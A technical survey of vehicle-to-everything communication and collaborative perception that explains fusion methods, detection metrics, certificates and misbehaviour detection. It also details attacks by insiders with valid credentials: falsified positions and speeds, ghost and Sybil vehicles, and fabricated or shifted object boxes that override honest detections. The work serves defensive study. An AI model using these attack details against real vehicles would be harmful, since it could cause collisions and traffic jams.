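# Attacks on V2X communication and collaborative perception

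## How vehicles share what they sense

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the wireless exchange of data between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units, road users or networks. In collaborative perception, also called cooperative perception, several vehicles or roadside units use V2X to pool their sensor information, and each vehicle detects objects from the pooled data instead of from its own sensors alone. The vehicle that receives and fuses the data is the ego vehicle, and the vehicles and roadside units that send it are its collaborators. Pooling lets the ego vehicle detect road users outside its line of sight, but it also makes the ego vehicle depend on data that others measured, processed and sent, which a dishonest sender can exploit.

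### What one vehicle cannot detect alone

When a driver wants to turn left at a T-junction, a row of vehicles at the roadside can hide the oncoming traffic. An automated car has the same problem. Most work on collaborative perception uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The laser pulses stop at the first solid surface, so a car behind a truck leaves no points, and better detection software cannot supply the missing points.

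Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) built this junction in a driving simulator for *OPV2V*. The turning car's scanner picked up nothing from several approaching cars, but other connected cars could see them, and combining the point clouds filled in what the turning car had missed. Distance causes a milder version of the same problem, because fewer laser points land on an object the further away it is. The survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a car receiving data from further up the road can react to braking several cars ahead before the vehicle directly in front slows down.

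### Status messages, object lists and sensor data

The simplest thing a vehicle can share is its own state. In the United States, vehicles send it in the Basic Safety Message, which carries position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second (Medam, 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*). The European counterpart is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), which Volkswagen cars sold in Europe already use (Bauder et al., 2023, *Cooperative Awareness Messages*).

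*Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), requires a vehicle to send between one and ten CAMs a second. The vehicle sends a new one when its heading has changed by more than 4°, its position by more than 4 m or its speed by more than 0.5 m/s since the last one, and after one second at the latest. A busy radio channel can lengthen the interval, up to the same one-second limit. A car at a steady 50 km/h covers 4 m in about 0.3 seconds, so it sends roughly three messages a second. Each message travels only a single hop, because receivers must not forward it.

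A status message describes only its sender, so a cyclist or an old car without a radio goes unreported, however many connected vehicles drive past. To fill that gap, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines the Collective Perception Message, in which a vehicle or roadside unit lists the objects its sensors have detected. Each entry gives at least a detection time and a position, and can include motion, size and a classification with a confidence level. The sender can also describe its sensors, their fields of view and the regions they cover, so that a receiver can work out which stretches of road are empty.

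Vehicles can also share raw sensor measurements or feature maps, which come from an earlier stage of processing. A feature map is a grid of numbers, laid over the ground plan, that a neural network computes from sensor data before it detects objects. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang et al., 2026) describes sharing feature maps as the central research direction for achieving accuracy within limited bandwidth. It also covers messages about planned manoeuvres, which help vehicles coordinate their driving but don't contribute to detection.

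### How researchers score detection

Two measures recur in nearly every experiment. The first, intersection over union (IoU), measures how well a detected box fits the real object. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if a car measures 4 m by 2 m from above and a detector places a box of the right size 1 m too far forward, the boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. Benchmarks usually require an IoU of at least 0.5 or 0.7, and this detection would pass only the lower threshold. A car at 36 km/h travels 1 m in 100 milliseconds, so a message that old is enough to cause an error of this size.

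Average precision (AP) scores a whole list of detections. Suppose there are three cars on the road and the detector reports three boxes, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first and third boxes match real cars, the second matches nothing, and one car is missed. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars found. Both are recalculated after each box, from the most confident to the least. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. After the last, both are 2/3. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which here is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. Without the false box, it would be 0.67. Papers often multiply AP by 100.

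Average precision (AP) covers every object in thousands of frames, so an attack that removes one car from the detections at one dangerous moment barely lowers it. Targeted attacks therefore need a separate measure, such as the share of attempts that succeed.

### Three ways to fuse the data

Every sensor measures from its own position, so the ego vehicle needs to know where each collaborator was and which way it faced. Collaborators send this information, called their pose, along with whatever data they share. The methods differ in how much collaborators process the data before sending them.

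In **early fusion**, the collaborator sends its raw point cloud. The ego vehicle uses the pose to rotate and shift the points into its own coordinate frame, adds them to its own cloud and runs one detector on the result. If a distant car returned five points to one scanner and ten to another, the detector has fifteen to work with. Early fusion preserves the most detail, but it works less well when poses or clocks are slightly off. Hu and colleagues point out that even a modest misalignment produces inconsistent geometry in the merged cloud.

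**Intermediate fusion** splits the neural network between the vehicles. In the version that Xu and colleagues introduced with OPV2V, the collaborator projects its points into the ego vehicle's frame, then runs the first part of the detector to obtain a feature map. A small encoder network compresses the map before it is sent. The ego vehicle decompresses it and aligns it with the other maps, so that each patch of ground has one set of numbers per vehicle. A fusion step merges these patch by patch, and the last layers of the network turn the merged map into boxes with confidence scores. Designs differ mainly in how they merge the maps. F-Cooper, an early system, takes the largest value at each location. OPV2V uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each vehicle's numbers. The attention was meant to favour informative observations over those disrupted by noise or distance,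 and was not designed to handle deliberately false data.

The sender and receiver must interpret feature maps in the same way. Mehr, Gohari and colleagues (2026) note in *SimBEV2X* that intermediate fusion assumes every vehicle has an identical feature extractor, and that performance falls sharply otherwise. This is a problem because competing manufacturers may use different extractors.

**Late fusion** avoids the problem by having each vehicle run its own complete detector and send only the finished boxes with their confidence scores. The ego vehicle's software places them on its own map and applies non-maximum suppression: where boxes overlap strongly, it keeps the most confident one and deletes the rest. A box that overlaps no other box stays. This uses little bandwidth and works with any detector, but it cannot recover an object that every local detector missed. It also handles conflicts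 crudely. *VeriFuse* (2026) proposes a late-fusion method to address this, arguing that fixed geometric rules cannot determine why two vehicles disagree. For example, a box reported by only one vehicle may mark a car that only that vehicle could detect, or it may mark nothing.

### What each method costs

The best comparison of fusion methods on real roads is *V2V4Real* by Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023). They drove two cars with LiDAR, a Tesla and a Ford Fusion, around Columbus, Ohio, never more than 150 m apart, and annotated about 20,000 LiDAR frames. They tested each fusion method with the same type of detector, once with instant transmission and once with the other car's data delayed by 100 milliseconds. The table below includes CoBEVT, which had the highest AP at an IoU of 0.5 among the five intermediate methods they tested.

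| Method | Data sent (MB) | AP at IoU 0.5 / 0.7, instant | AP at IoU 0.5 / 0.7, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 39.8 / 22.0 | 39.8 / 22.0 |
| Late fusion | 0.003 | 55.0 / 26.7 | 50.2 / 22.4 |
| Early fusion | 0.96 | 59.7 / 32.1 | 52.1 / 25.8 |
| Intermediate fusion (CoBEVT) | 0.20 | 66.5 / 36.0 | 58.6 / 29.7 |

Sharing helps most at long range. Between 50 and 100 m, a car on its own scored an AP of 4.8 at an IoU of 0.5, while late fusion scored 36.2 and CoBEVT 49.1. Within 30 m, sharing adds much less, and at the stricter IoU threshold late fusion lowered AP from 42.6 to 36.8, probably because non-maximum suppression sometimes keeps a collaborator's confident but slightly misplaced box and discards the ego vehicle's better one.

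Errors in pose (position and heading) make this worse. *mmCooper* (2025) reports results on the same dataset with a 100-millisecond delay and small pose errors. Late fusion reached an AP of 17.8 at an IoU of 0.7, below the 24.7 of a car that shared nothing, while intermediate fusion reached 28.8. Poorly aligned data from honest vehicles can therefore harm detection, and a defence has to distinguish this from an attack.

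At the scanner's ten frames a second, the sizes in the table come to about 77 megabits a second for early fusion, 16 for intermediate and 0.25 for late. *SGCP* (2026) gives rougher ranges of over 100 megabits a second per link for early fusion and typically under 10 for late. Mehr and colleagues say early fusion exceeds the capacity of current V2X systems. The figure for intermediate fusion depends on how much the feature maps are compressed. *V2V4Real* compressed them 32-fold before sending, which implies an original of more than 6 MB, several times the size of the raw scan. Further compression seems possible, since Xu and colleagues compressed OPV2V feature maps 4,096-fold in simulation and lost only about 3% in accuracy.

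The methods rank in the same order on their simulated benchmark. With the widely used PointPillar detector, AP at an IoU of 0.7 rose from 60.2 without sharing to 78.1 with late fusion, 80.0 with early fusion and 81.5 with intermediate fusion. Accuracy also rose with the number of connected cars at a busy junction, but more slowly after the fourth, by which point the cars already covered most of the blind spots.

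### Where an attacker's change enters

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, wrote the whole process as one formula:

y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

V is the sensor data of the victim, which is the ego vehicle. A is the attacker's sensor data, and X₁ to Xₙ are the data of the honest collaborators. The function f stands for everything that happens before sharing, g for everything that happens after, and y for the list of objects that comes out. An honest participant sends f(A). An attacker sends f(A) + δ, where δ is the perturbation, the change added to otherwise genuine data, and the victim's result shifts from y to y′:

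y′ = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

The plus sign means ordinary addition for a feature map, but for a point cloud or an object list it stands for adding, moving or deleting points or boxes. The attacker's aim may be spoofing, which makes the victim detect an object that is not there, or removal, which makes it miss one that is. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises I(y′), a score for how well the attack works, subject to constraints C(δ) that keep the data believable. For example, LiDAR points must lie at angles where the scanner fires its laser, and a solid object must cast a shadow in the point cloud. The change must also be ready in time for the victim's next fusion step.

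The type of fusion determines how much processing lies between δ and y′. In late fusion, f contains the entire detector and g does little more than delete overlapping boxes, so a false box passes almost directly into the result. Zhang and colleagues consider this case trivial and leave it out of their experiments. In early fusion, f does almost nothing and g contains the whole detector, which has to detect a car in the fabricated points for the attack to work. In intermediate fusion, δ passes through the second part of the network, where small changes to many numbers can have effects that are hard to predict without a copy of the model.

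The formula still includes the victim's own data, which sometimes contradict the attacker's. But f(V) is sparsest behind obstacles and at long range, where sharing helps most, so the victim's own sensors are least likely to expose a false object there.

### Signatures, certificates and pseudonyms

V2X systems protect messages with digital signatures. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one bit of the message has changed in transit. A certificate, signed by an authority, ties the public key to an enrolled device. In North America, the IEEE 1609.2 standard defines this infrastructure, and the Security Credential Management System supplies vehicles with certificates. In Europe, the certificate also lists what its holder may send. For example, it can permit a vehicle to send cooperative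 awareness messages (CAMs) and to send them in a particular role. ETSI requires receivers to check a CAM against these permissions.

If a car used a single permanent certificate, anyone with a radio receiver could follow it across a city. Each vehicle therefore holds a set of short-lived pseudonym certificates, which prove membership without revealing a lasting identity, and switches between them. When the certificate changes, ETSI requires a vehicle that sends object lists to change its station number too and to report every object as newly detected, since similarities between successive messages could link the old identity to the new one. This privacy measure also weakens security, because a receiver that keeps a record of a sender's past errors cannot match that record to the sender's new identity.

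According to Medam, whose paper proposes an architecture and reports no tests, these measures stop a device without enrolment from injecting acceptable messages, and timestamps and expiry dates help to catch old messages that someone records and replays. A signature proves which credential signed a message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that its contents are true. If a car's software reports a position 50 m from where the car really is, the signature on that report is still valid. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker changes the data before the protocol software wraps and protects it. Secure hardware that shields the perception software from its owner could make this harder, but they regard it as difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use.

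Both ETSI specifications leave it optional for a receiver to check whether a message's content is plausible. According to the specification on collective perception, a receiver may be able to identify data manipulated at the source if enough independent sources have not been compromised.

### Insiders and outsiders

An insider controls a participant with valid credentials, so its false messages carry valid signatures. An outsider lacks these credentials and attacks from within radio range by jamming the channel, replaying recorded messages or transmitting counterfeit satellite signals. An outsider can still cause a false message to carry a valid signature. If its counterfeit signals give an uncompromised car a wrong position, the car will sign and send that position.

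Most research on collaborative perception assumes that the attacker is an insider. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who physically controls at least one vehicle in the group and can manipulate its sensors, tamper with its software and send arbitrary data, but cannot break the cryptography or take over the honest vehicles. They also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's model, including its weights. This is reasonable for intermediate fusion, because every participating vehicle needs the shared model on board, so an insider already has a copy.

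Most defences work only if some honest vehicles are nearby. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that controlling every car around a victim on a busy road would be expensive. The argument is weaker on a quiet road. The simulated scenes of *OPV2V* contain about three connected vehicles on average, and the recordings of *V2V4Real* contain two. If one of two vehicles is the attacker, the victim has no third view to compare with its own and the attacker's.

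## False messages from vehicles with valid credentials

The simplest way for an insider to mislead other vehicles is to change a number in the status messages that their own car signs and sends. Researchers use the term "misbehaviour" for incorrect data in an otherwise authentic message. They studied it long before vehicles shared feature maps, and current studies still use many of the attacks and checks from that period.

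### What a sender can falsify

| Attack | What the attacker sends |
|---|---|
| Constant position | The same false position in every message |
| Constant offset | The true position, shifted by the same distance and direction every time |
| Random position | A new random position in each message, either anywhere in the area or near the car |
| Eventual stop | Normal messages at first, then the same position over and over, as if the car had stopped |
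| False speed | A fixed, random or shifted speed instead of the true one |
| Deliberate delay | Correct values, sent late |
| Replay | Data from an earlier message |
| Flooding | Messages at far above the normal rate |
| Ghost vehicle | Messages from a vehicle that does not exist |
| Sybil attack | Messages under many identities, so that one sender poses as many vehicles |

Ghost vehicles and Sybil attacks are often combined, because an attacker with many identities can assign each one to a nonexistent car. Medam describes how an attacker could use dozens or hundreds of these ghost vehicles to fake a traffic jam or trigger widespread braking.

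Signatures and timestamps limit an outsider to two of these attacks: replaying a recorded message before it expires, and flooding the channel with unsigned messages. Receivers discard unsigned messages, but the messages still take up radio capacity. Recording messages is not difficult. *V2X Wardriving* (2026), a talk at the security conference TROOPERS, covered how to study the protocols with off-the-shelf components.

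An insider can carry out every attack in the table. To replay old data, the insider copies the values into a new message, adds the current time and signs it. The insider can hide a deliberate delay in the same way. Only the Sybil attack requires extra credentials, one for each phantom. Medam mentions cloned credentials and revoked ones that receivers do not yet know have been revoked. If several of a car's pseudonym certificates are valid at the same time, an insider could also use them in parallel. The certificate system can therefore limit how many phantoms one insider creates.

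### Checking a message step by step

When a car sends ten messages a second, a receiving car has 100 milliseconds to process each one before the next arrives. Medam's proposed design reserves 10 of those milliseconds for security checks, so the checks have to be simple.

The receiver can first check whether a single message is plausible. Radio range is limited, so a message that arrives directly from another car cannot come from 5 km away, whatever position it contains. *VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) tested this check, called the acceptance range threshold, with limits between 100 and 800 m. It also tested the sudden appearance warning, which flags an unknown sender whose first message places it close by, since real cars normally approach from a distance. A car that has just pulled out of a garage or changed its pseudonym would fail this second check.

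The strength of the received signal provides another clue, because signals weaken with distance. The method in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) compares the distance d that follows from the reported position with an estimate e from the signal, and drops the message if

|d − e| > τe

where τ is the tolerance. Suppose a car claims to be 100 m away and the signal suggests 200 m. The difference is half the estimate, so the message fails for any τ below 0.5. Signal estimates are noisy, and honest messages sometimes fail too. During tuning, the researchers found that lowering a sender's trust score after each failure reduced trust in honest vehicles, so their design drops the message and leaves the score alone. The check doesn't work on forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

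With two messages from the same sender, the receiver can check whether the position and speed agree. In a simulation by Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, one attacker's car stood still while reporting a speed of 46.19 m/s, or about 166 km/h. Cars in this simulation normally sent one message a second. If the attacker falsified only the speed, two successive messages would contain the same position, and the receiver could calculate:

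- speed implied by the positions: 0 m ÷ 1 s = 0 m/s
- speed in the message: 46.19 m/s
- difference: 46.19 m/s

Van der Heijden and colleagues call this the simple speed check. They tried thresholds from 2.5 to 25 m/s, and this message would fail the check at every one.

A check that compares a vehicle's reported speed with the speed implied by its change in position can also flag honest vehicles. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s travels 12 m in the next second, which implies an average speed of 12 m/s, but it then correctly reports a speed of 9 m/s. Sending ten messages a second instead of one reduces this difference from 3 m/s to 0.3 m/s but makes the check more sensitive to positioning errors. If the position error changes by 1 m between two messages, the implied speed is wrong by 10 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

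A constant offset defeats the speed check. If p₁ and p₂ are the true positions and c is the offset, the receiver calculates the movement as (p₂ + c) − (p₁ + c) = p₂ − p₁, which is the true movement. The offset in the VeReMi dataset places a car about 290 m from its true position, but its speed still matches its reported path.

The receiver's own sensors can expose a false position. If a car reports that it is 40 m ahead in the same lane and the receiver's radar finds empty road there, the report is false. The sensors cannot check a position behind a truck or around a corner, but other vehicles may have a view of it. Gaber and colleagues describe an earlier system, MISO-V, that used neighbouring vehicles' observations to reject a ghost vehicle at a T-junction. Rejecting it changed the tested car's driving decision.

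### From a suspicious message to a revoked certificate

Dropping a message protects only the car that drops it. To get the attacker removed from the network, the car has to report the sender to a misbehaviour authority, an organisation that collects and investigates such reports. *Simulation Framework for Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Networks* (Kamel, Ansari and colleagues, 2020) presents F2MD, an open-source simulator for this process. Its simulated cars check the messages they receive for plausibility and consistency, and can report anomalies to an authority.

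If the authority concludes that the sender is dishonest or faulty, it can have the sender's credentials revoked. Receivers must then be told that the certificates are no longer valid, or the issuer can stop supplying new ones and let the old ones expire. Either method takes far longer than the fraction of a second in which a car must decide whether to brake, so revocation only limits how long an attacker can continue, and the local checks have to deal with each message as it arrives. The authority also has to consider that a report may falsely accuse an honest car.

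Medam points out that strict filtering may cause a crash if a receiver drops a genuine emergency braking alert. In Medam's untested design, a car can accept, drop or quarantine a message, or pass it to a roadside unit, which it tends to do in uncertain cases. The roadside unit then has up to 50 milliseconds to compare the message with data from other vehicles.

Revocation also depends on the organisations that issue credentials. In Europe, a certificate is trusted if it traces back to a root authority on the European Certificate Trust List, which the European Commission publishes. ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems, warns that a certificate provider may lose its place on such lists after a security incident or if it departs from its published practices. The EU regulation that would set common requirements is not yet binding, according to the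 certification company TÜV NORD.

The security researcher Q Misell examined this system in a 2026 talk, *All Cars Are Broadcasting*. According to a summary in *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (Laskov, 2026), Misell found the security architecture acceptable but its implementation faulty, and identified the organisations that establish trust as the weakest link. The summary is very short and does not give Misell's evidence. If Misell is right, the finding affects most defences in this field, because they assume these organisations can be trusted. For example, *IPEK* (2026), a scheme for detecting insiders who lie about road events, assumes that the certificate authority and all roadside units are trustworthy, always reachable and free of resource limits.

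Roadside units are an obvious weak point in that assumption. A contributor to the hacker magazine *Phrack* owns several and reports that only four screws secure them. Someone with brief physical access could gain lasting control of a unit without soldering and so become an insider.

### VeReMi and the detectors tested on it

Before 2018, most research groups tested detectors in their own simulations and few released their code, so their results were hard to compare. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore published VeReMi, a set of message logs from 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg. They combined five position attacks with three traffic densities and three shares of attackers (10%, 20% and 30%), and ran each combination five times. Each run lasted 100 seconds and contained between 35 and 519 vehicles. The logs record what every car received, and a separate file contains the true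 positions and speeds.

The team ran four simple checks on the logs, and none worked against every attack:

- The acceptance range threshold did well against constant and random positions, but struggled with positions close to the real one.
- The simple speed check was surprisingly good at catching random offsets and performed very poorly against constant ones.
- A check for cars that barely move caught the eventual stop. Against constant offsets in dense traffic, only 30% of the messages it flagged were false, which is what random guessing would achieve when 30% of cars are attackers.
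- The sudden appearance warning never outperformed the others.

Van der Heijden and colleagues concluded that researchers should combine checks, since the acceptance range threshold and the speed check catch different attacks.

The dataset has two successors. *VeReMi Extension* (2020), generated with F2MD, adds false speeds, delays, replay, flooding, Sybil attacks and realistic sensor errors. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) moves the simulation to Ingolstadt and contains 15 attacks, including false headings and feigned braking. It uses separate parts of the city for training and testing, so that a detector cannot score well by memorising local roads. According to the project's overview of its datasets, the attacks in *VeReMi NextGen* are harder to detect than those in *VeReMi Extension*.

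Recent detectors learn from examples instead of following fixed rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) compares two of them on *VeReMi Extension*. One is a neural network that processes recent messages in sequence. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct decisions and penalties for errors, and the largest penalties were for missed attacks. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and receives the same messages as one long list of numbers. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In the columns marked "20% missing", a fifth of the values were deleted at random.

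| Attack | Reinforcement learning, complete data | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete data | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Constant offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Deliberate delay | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

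With complete data, the neural network beat XGBoost on every attack. Delayed messages were the hardest for both, probably because all their values were true a moment earlier and the position and speed still agree. The score of 0.98 for constant offsets is surprising because the simple speed check cannot detect them at all. Sedar and Kalalas do not explain which clues the network used. If it learned which positions are off the road, for example, the result might not carry over to another city.

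Random gaps are also a harsh test. With 20% of the data missing, the neural network's scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.93 when the gaps followed patterns in the data, as they might when a building blocks the signal.

Sedar and Kalalas then simulated an attacker who knows the average and spread of each input, but not the detector's internal workings, and fills these gaps with false values that fit the normal statistics. They tested this on attacks that report random speeds, which both detectors had caught almost perfectly before. The neural network now missed between 58% and 78% of attacks, depending on the type and number of gaps. XGBoost missed under 1% in some conditions and 35% in the worst. The neural network's accuracy stayed around 0.9, so monitoring accuracy alone would have revealed little. However, Sedar and Kalalas altered recorded data and did not show how an attacker on the road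 would get these values into the detector's input.

In a related attack, the attacker deliberately deletes values and replaces them with misleading ones. The neural network was more robust to this attack, though neither detector was more robust in general. The network's F1 score fell gradually to 0.93 at the highest intensity, while XGBoost's dropped to 0.83 at a much lower intensity.

Attackers can also interfere with a learned detector while it is being trained. In federated learning, many vehicles train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and a dishonest participant can contribute examples that weaken it. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) considers examples with correct labels, which are harder to reject than mislabelled ones. Many false messages in *VeReMi Extension* have unusual values, but some have values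 that overlap with those of honest messages, and the attack exploits this overlap.

### What VeReMi's attacks leave untested

VeReMi's attackers follow fixed rules and never adapt to the detector. In the original dataset, every constant-position attacker claims the same position, and every constant-offset attacker adds the same offset. A learned detector could memorise these values and would then fail against an attacker who used different ones. The original dataset also has no runs that mix attack types.

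Attackers are far more common in these datasets than they are likely to be on the road. In *VeReMi Extension*, 30% of vehicles are attackers, and in *VeReMi NextGen*, 20% are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of false messages and 1% of true ones. If 30% of messages are false, about 98% of its flags are correct. If only one message in a thousand is false, about 9% of the same detector's flags are correct, and most reports to the misbehaviour authority would be about honest drivers. High precision on VeReMi therefore does not show that a detector's reports would justify revoking anyone's certificate.

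The newer datasets also leave out received signal strength, which the original included, so researchers cannot use them to test checks that estimate a sender's distance from its signal.

A more fundamental limitation is that the simulated cars don't react to the false messages recorded in the logs. Researchers can use the logs to measure detection, but not to determine whether a missed attack would have caused a crash or gone unnoticed.

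### From false messages to traffic jams and collisions

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first detailed studies of the physical effects of false messages. It analysed a traffic signal system, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, that sets green phases according to the positions and speeds that cars report. While many cars lack radios, the system has to estimate how many are waiting, partly from the position of the last connected car in the queue. A single false report of a stopped car far from the junction therefore makes it add a long line of nonexistent cars to its estimate, and the signal gives them green time.

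In their simulations, one attacking vehicle could make traffic flow 23.4% worse than it would have been without the system, without breaking any cryptography. During the worst jams, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. Messages from traffic signals to cars also carry risks. Medam notes that a replayed message could mislead cars about a signal's current phase.

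Gaber and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to the reactions of individual cars. They built a closed-loop test, in which the victim's reaction to an attack affects what happens next. One program simulates traffic and another the radio network. Attackers' cars alter their messages before sending them, using any of 76 attack profiles in nine groups. Receiving cars run three applications, which follow the car ahead, respond to emergency braking alerts and warn of collisions at junctions. If more than one requests a change of speed, the braking application takes priority, followed by the junction application and then the following application. The car then sends its new movement to other cars in its next message.

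The team ran the same hour of traffic eleven times: once without attacks, once for each group of attacks, and once with all groups combined. Each run included 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 were honest cars that acted on received messages. In the table, "speed requests" are requests that came from an attacked message and were selected by the software. A collision counts as linked to an attack if one of the cars was following such a request at the time.

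| Attacks in the run | Speed requests | Collisions | Linked to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 33 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 3,925 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 1,125 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading | 221 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 1,194 | 66 | 0 |
| Replay | 229 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding | 1,316 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghosts | 1,073 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on safety applications | 211 | 60 | 1 |
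| All combined | 514 | 66 | 7 |

False speeds clearly had the largest effect, with 39 more collisions than in the run without attacks. The other differences, from six fewer to ten more, are too small to interpret because Gaber and colleagues ran each case only once. If collisions happen independently, two runs with an average of 66 collisions would typically differ by about 11 by chance. Flooding produced about twice as many attacker messages as most other attacks, but no additional collisions.

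Collision totals can also miss dangerous moments. Pairs of cars came within 1.5 seconds of colliding 794 times in the run without attacks and 861 times in the run with false vehicle dimensions, although both runs had 66 collisions.

The stationary car in the worked example comes from this experiment. The car behind it was creeping forward at 0.57 m/s when it received the false speed of 46.19 m/s. Its following application requested 18 m/s, the car accelerated, and two seconds later it hit the stationary car at 6.57 m/s.

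These speeds imply that the two cars were only about 7 m apart, close enough that a real car's radar or camera would almost certainly have detected the obstacle. The simulation had no such safeguard, because Gaber and colleagues turned off the traffic simulator's safe-distance rule whenever a car was following a request from its applications. This may also help explain the 66 collisions that occurred without any attack. The cars also did not run plausibility checks, and the simple speed check from 2018 would probably have caught this message. The experiment therefore shows how a false message can lead to a crash when there are no safeguards, but not how often this would happen to a car with its own sensors and basic checks. The researchers also disabled message security, so the results for false identities do not reflect any limit that certificates would place on the number of phantoms.

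In one sequence from the combined run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and an honest car behind it began to move. That car then broadcast its real movement in an unaltered message. Less than a second after the first honest car had reacted, another honest car received this message and also accelerated from rest. Better checks on individual messages would not solve this problem, because the second car was responding to true information from an honest sender and a plausibility check would have found nothing wrong.

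## Fabricated point clouds and object lists

A vehicle that shares object lists or sensor data reports on its surroundings, so an insider can lie about other road users as well as their own car. In late fusion, the attacker only has to edit a list of boxes, whereas early fusion requires them to fabricate laser measurements that make the victim's detector find a nonexistent car or miss a real one.

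### Adding and deleting boxes

Suppose a victim exchanges object lists with an honest collaborator and an attacker. All three detect car P. A truck hides car Q from the victim, but the other two detect it. The victim merges the lists with non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the highest-confidence box among those that overlap strongly. The table shows the boxes and confidence scores in each list. G is a ghost car that the attacker invents.

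| List | No attack | Attacker adds G | Attacker omits Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | P 0.90 | P 0.90 | P 0.90 |
| Honest collaborator | P 0.80, Q 0.85 | P 0.80, Q 0.85 | P 0.80, Q 0.85 |
| Attacker | P 0.85, Q 0.70 | P 0.85, Q 0.70, G 0.99 | P 0.85 |
| Merged | P 0.90, Q 0.85 | P 0.90, Q 0.85, G 0.99 | P 0.90, Q 0.85 |

The ghost stays in the merged list because no other box overlaps it and the attacker can give it any confidence score. If the attacker omits Q, the merged list still includes it, because the honest collaborator reports it and a box is not penalized for being missing from another list.

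Zhang and colleagues designed no special attack for late fusion, but they ran this simple version as a baseline on 300 simulated cases each of spoofing and removal. Spoofing succeeded in 98.7% of cases and removal in only one case (0.3%). Each case involved three to five connected vehicles and a target less than 30 m from the victim, so an honest vehicle almost always had a view of the target. If only the attacker can detect a car, omitting it always works, although the victim then has no less information than it would without sharing.

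A victim could reject ghosts by accepting only objects that at least two vehicles report. In the example, this rule would exclude G, but it would also let the attacker remove Q by not reporting it, which would leave only one report. Even without an attack, the rule would discard every object that only one vehicle can detect, and finding such objects is a main reason for sharing.

In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that counts a missing box as evidence against an object only if the sender declares that location visible. Under this rule, the victim's list would not be evidence either way about Q, and the honest collaborator and the attacker would contradict each other. Jiahao Zhang (2022), in a poster on attacks against shared perception, calls this a "word against word" conflict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can remain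 unresolved when only one honest vehicle observes the object and both senders have similar trust scores.

An attacker who cannot delete a car from the merged list may still be able to move it. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) points out that a shifted box can override the correct one during non-maximum suppression. The attacker reports the real car slightly out of place with very high confidence, and the software deletes the correct box as a duplicate. The overlap threshold limits the shift. For a car 4 m long, a box moved forwards by s metres has an IoU of (4 − s) / (4 + s) with the original. If the software deletes boxes with an IoU above 0.5, the attacker can move the car by up to 1.3 m. With a threshold of 0.15, the limit is almost 3 m. For a car 2 m wide, the sideways limits are about 0.7 m and 1.5 m, which can be enough to put the car in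 the wrong lane. The 0.3% figure does not cover this attack, because Zhang and colleagues counted a removal as successful only if no box overlapped the target.

The *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025) also describes late-fusion systems that use an adapted Kalman filter instead of non-maximum suppression. The filter combines uncertain measurements into one estimate, so a shifted report would pull the estimate towards the false position rather than replace the honest vehicle's report.

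### Falsified collective perception messages

*V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis et al., 2021) analysed an early specification of Collective Perception Messages (CPMs), the European format for object lists, and identified 16 attacks. It rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low, based on how easily an attacker could repeat them, how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to detect. These ratings are expert judgements rather than experimental results.

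Ansari and colleagues give several examples:

- **False sensor range.** A car whose sensors reach 100 m declares a range of 200 m and reports an object at 190 m. A receiver that checks whether objects lie within the declared range finds nothing wrong.
- **False free space.** The sender marks an area as empty although an object is there. The receiver can check this only once it has a line of sight to the area.
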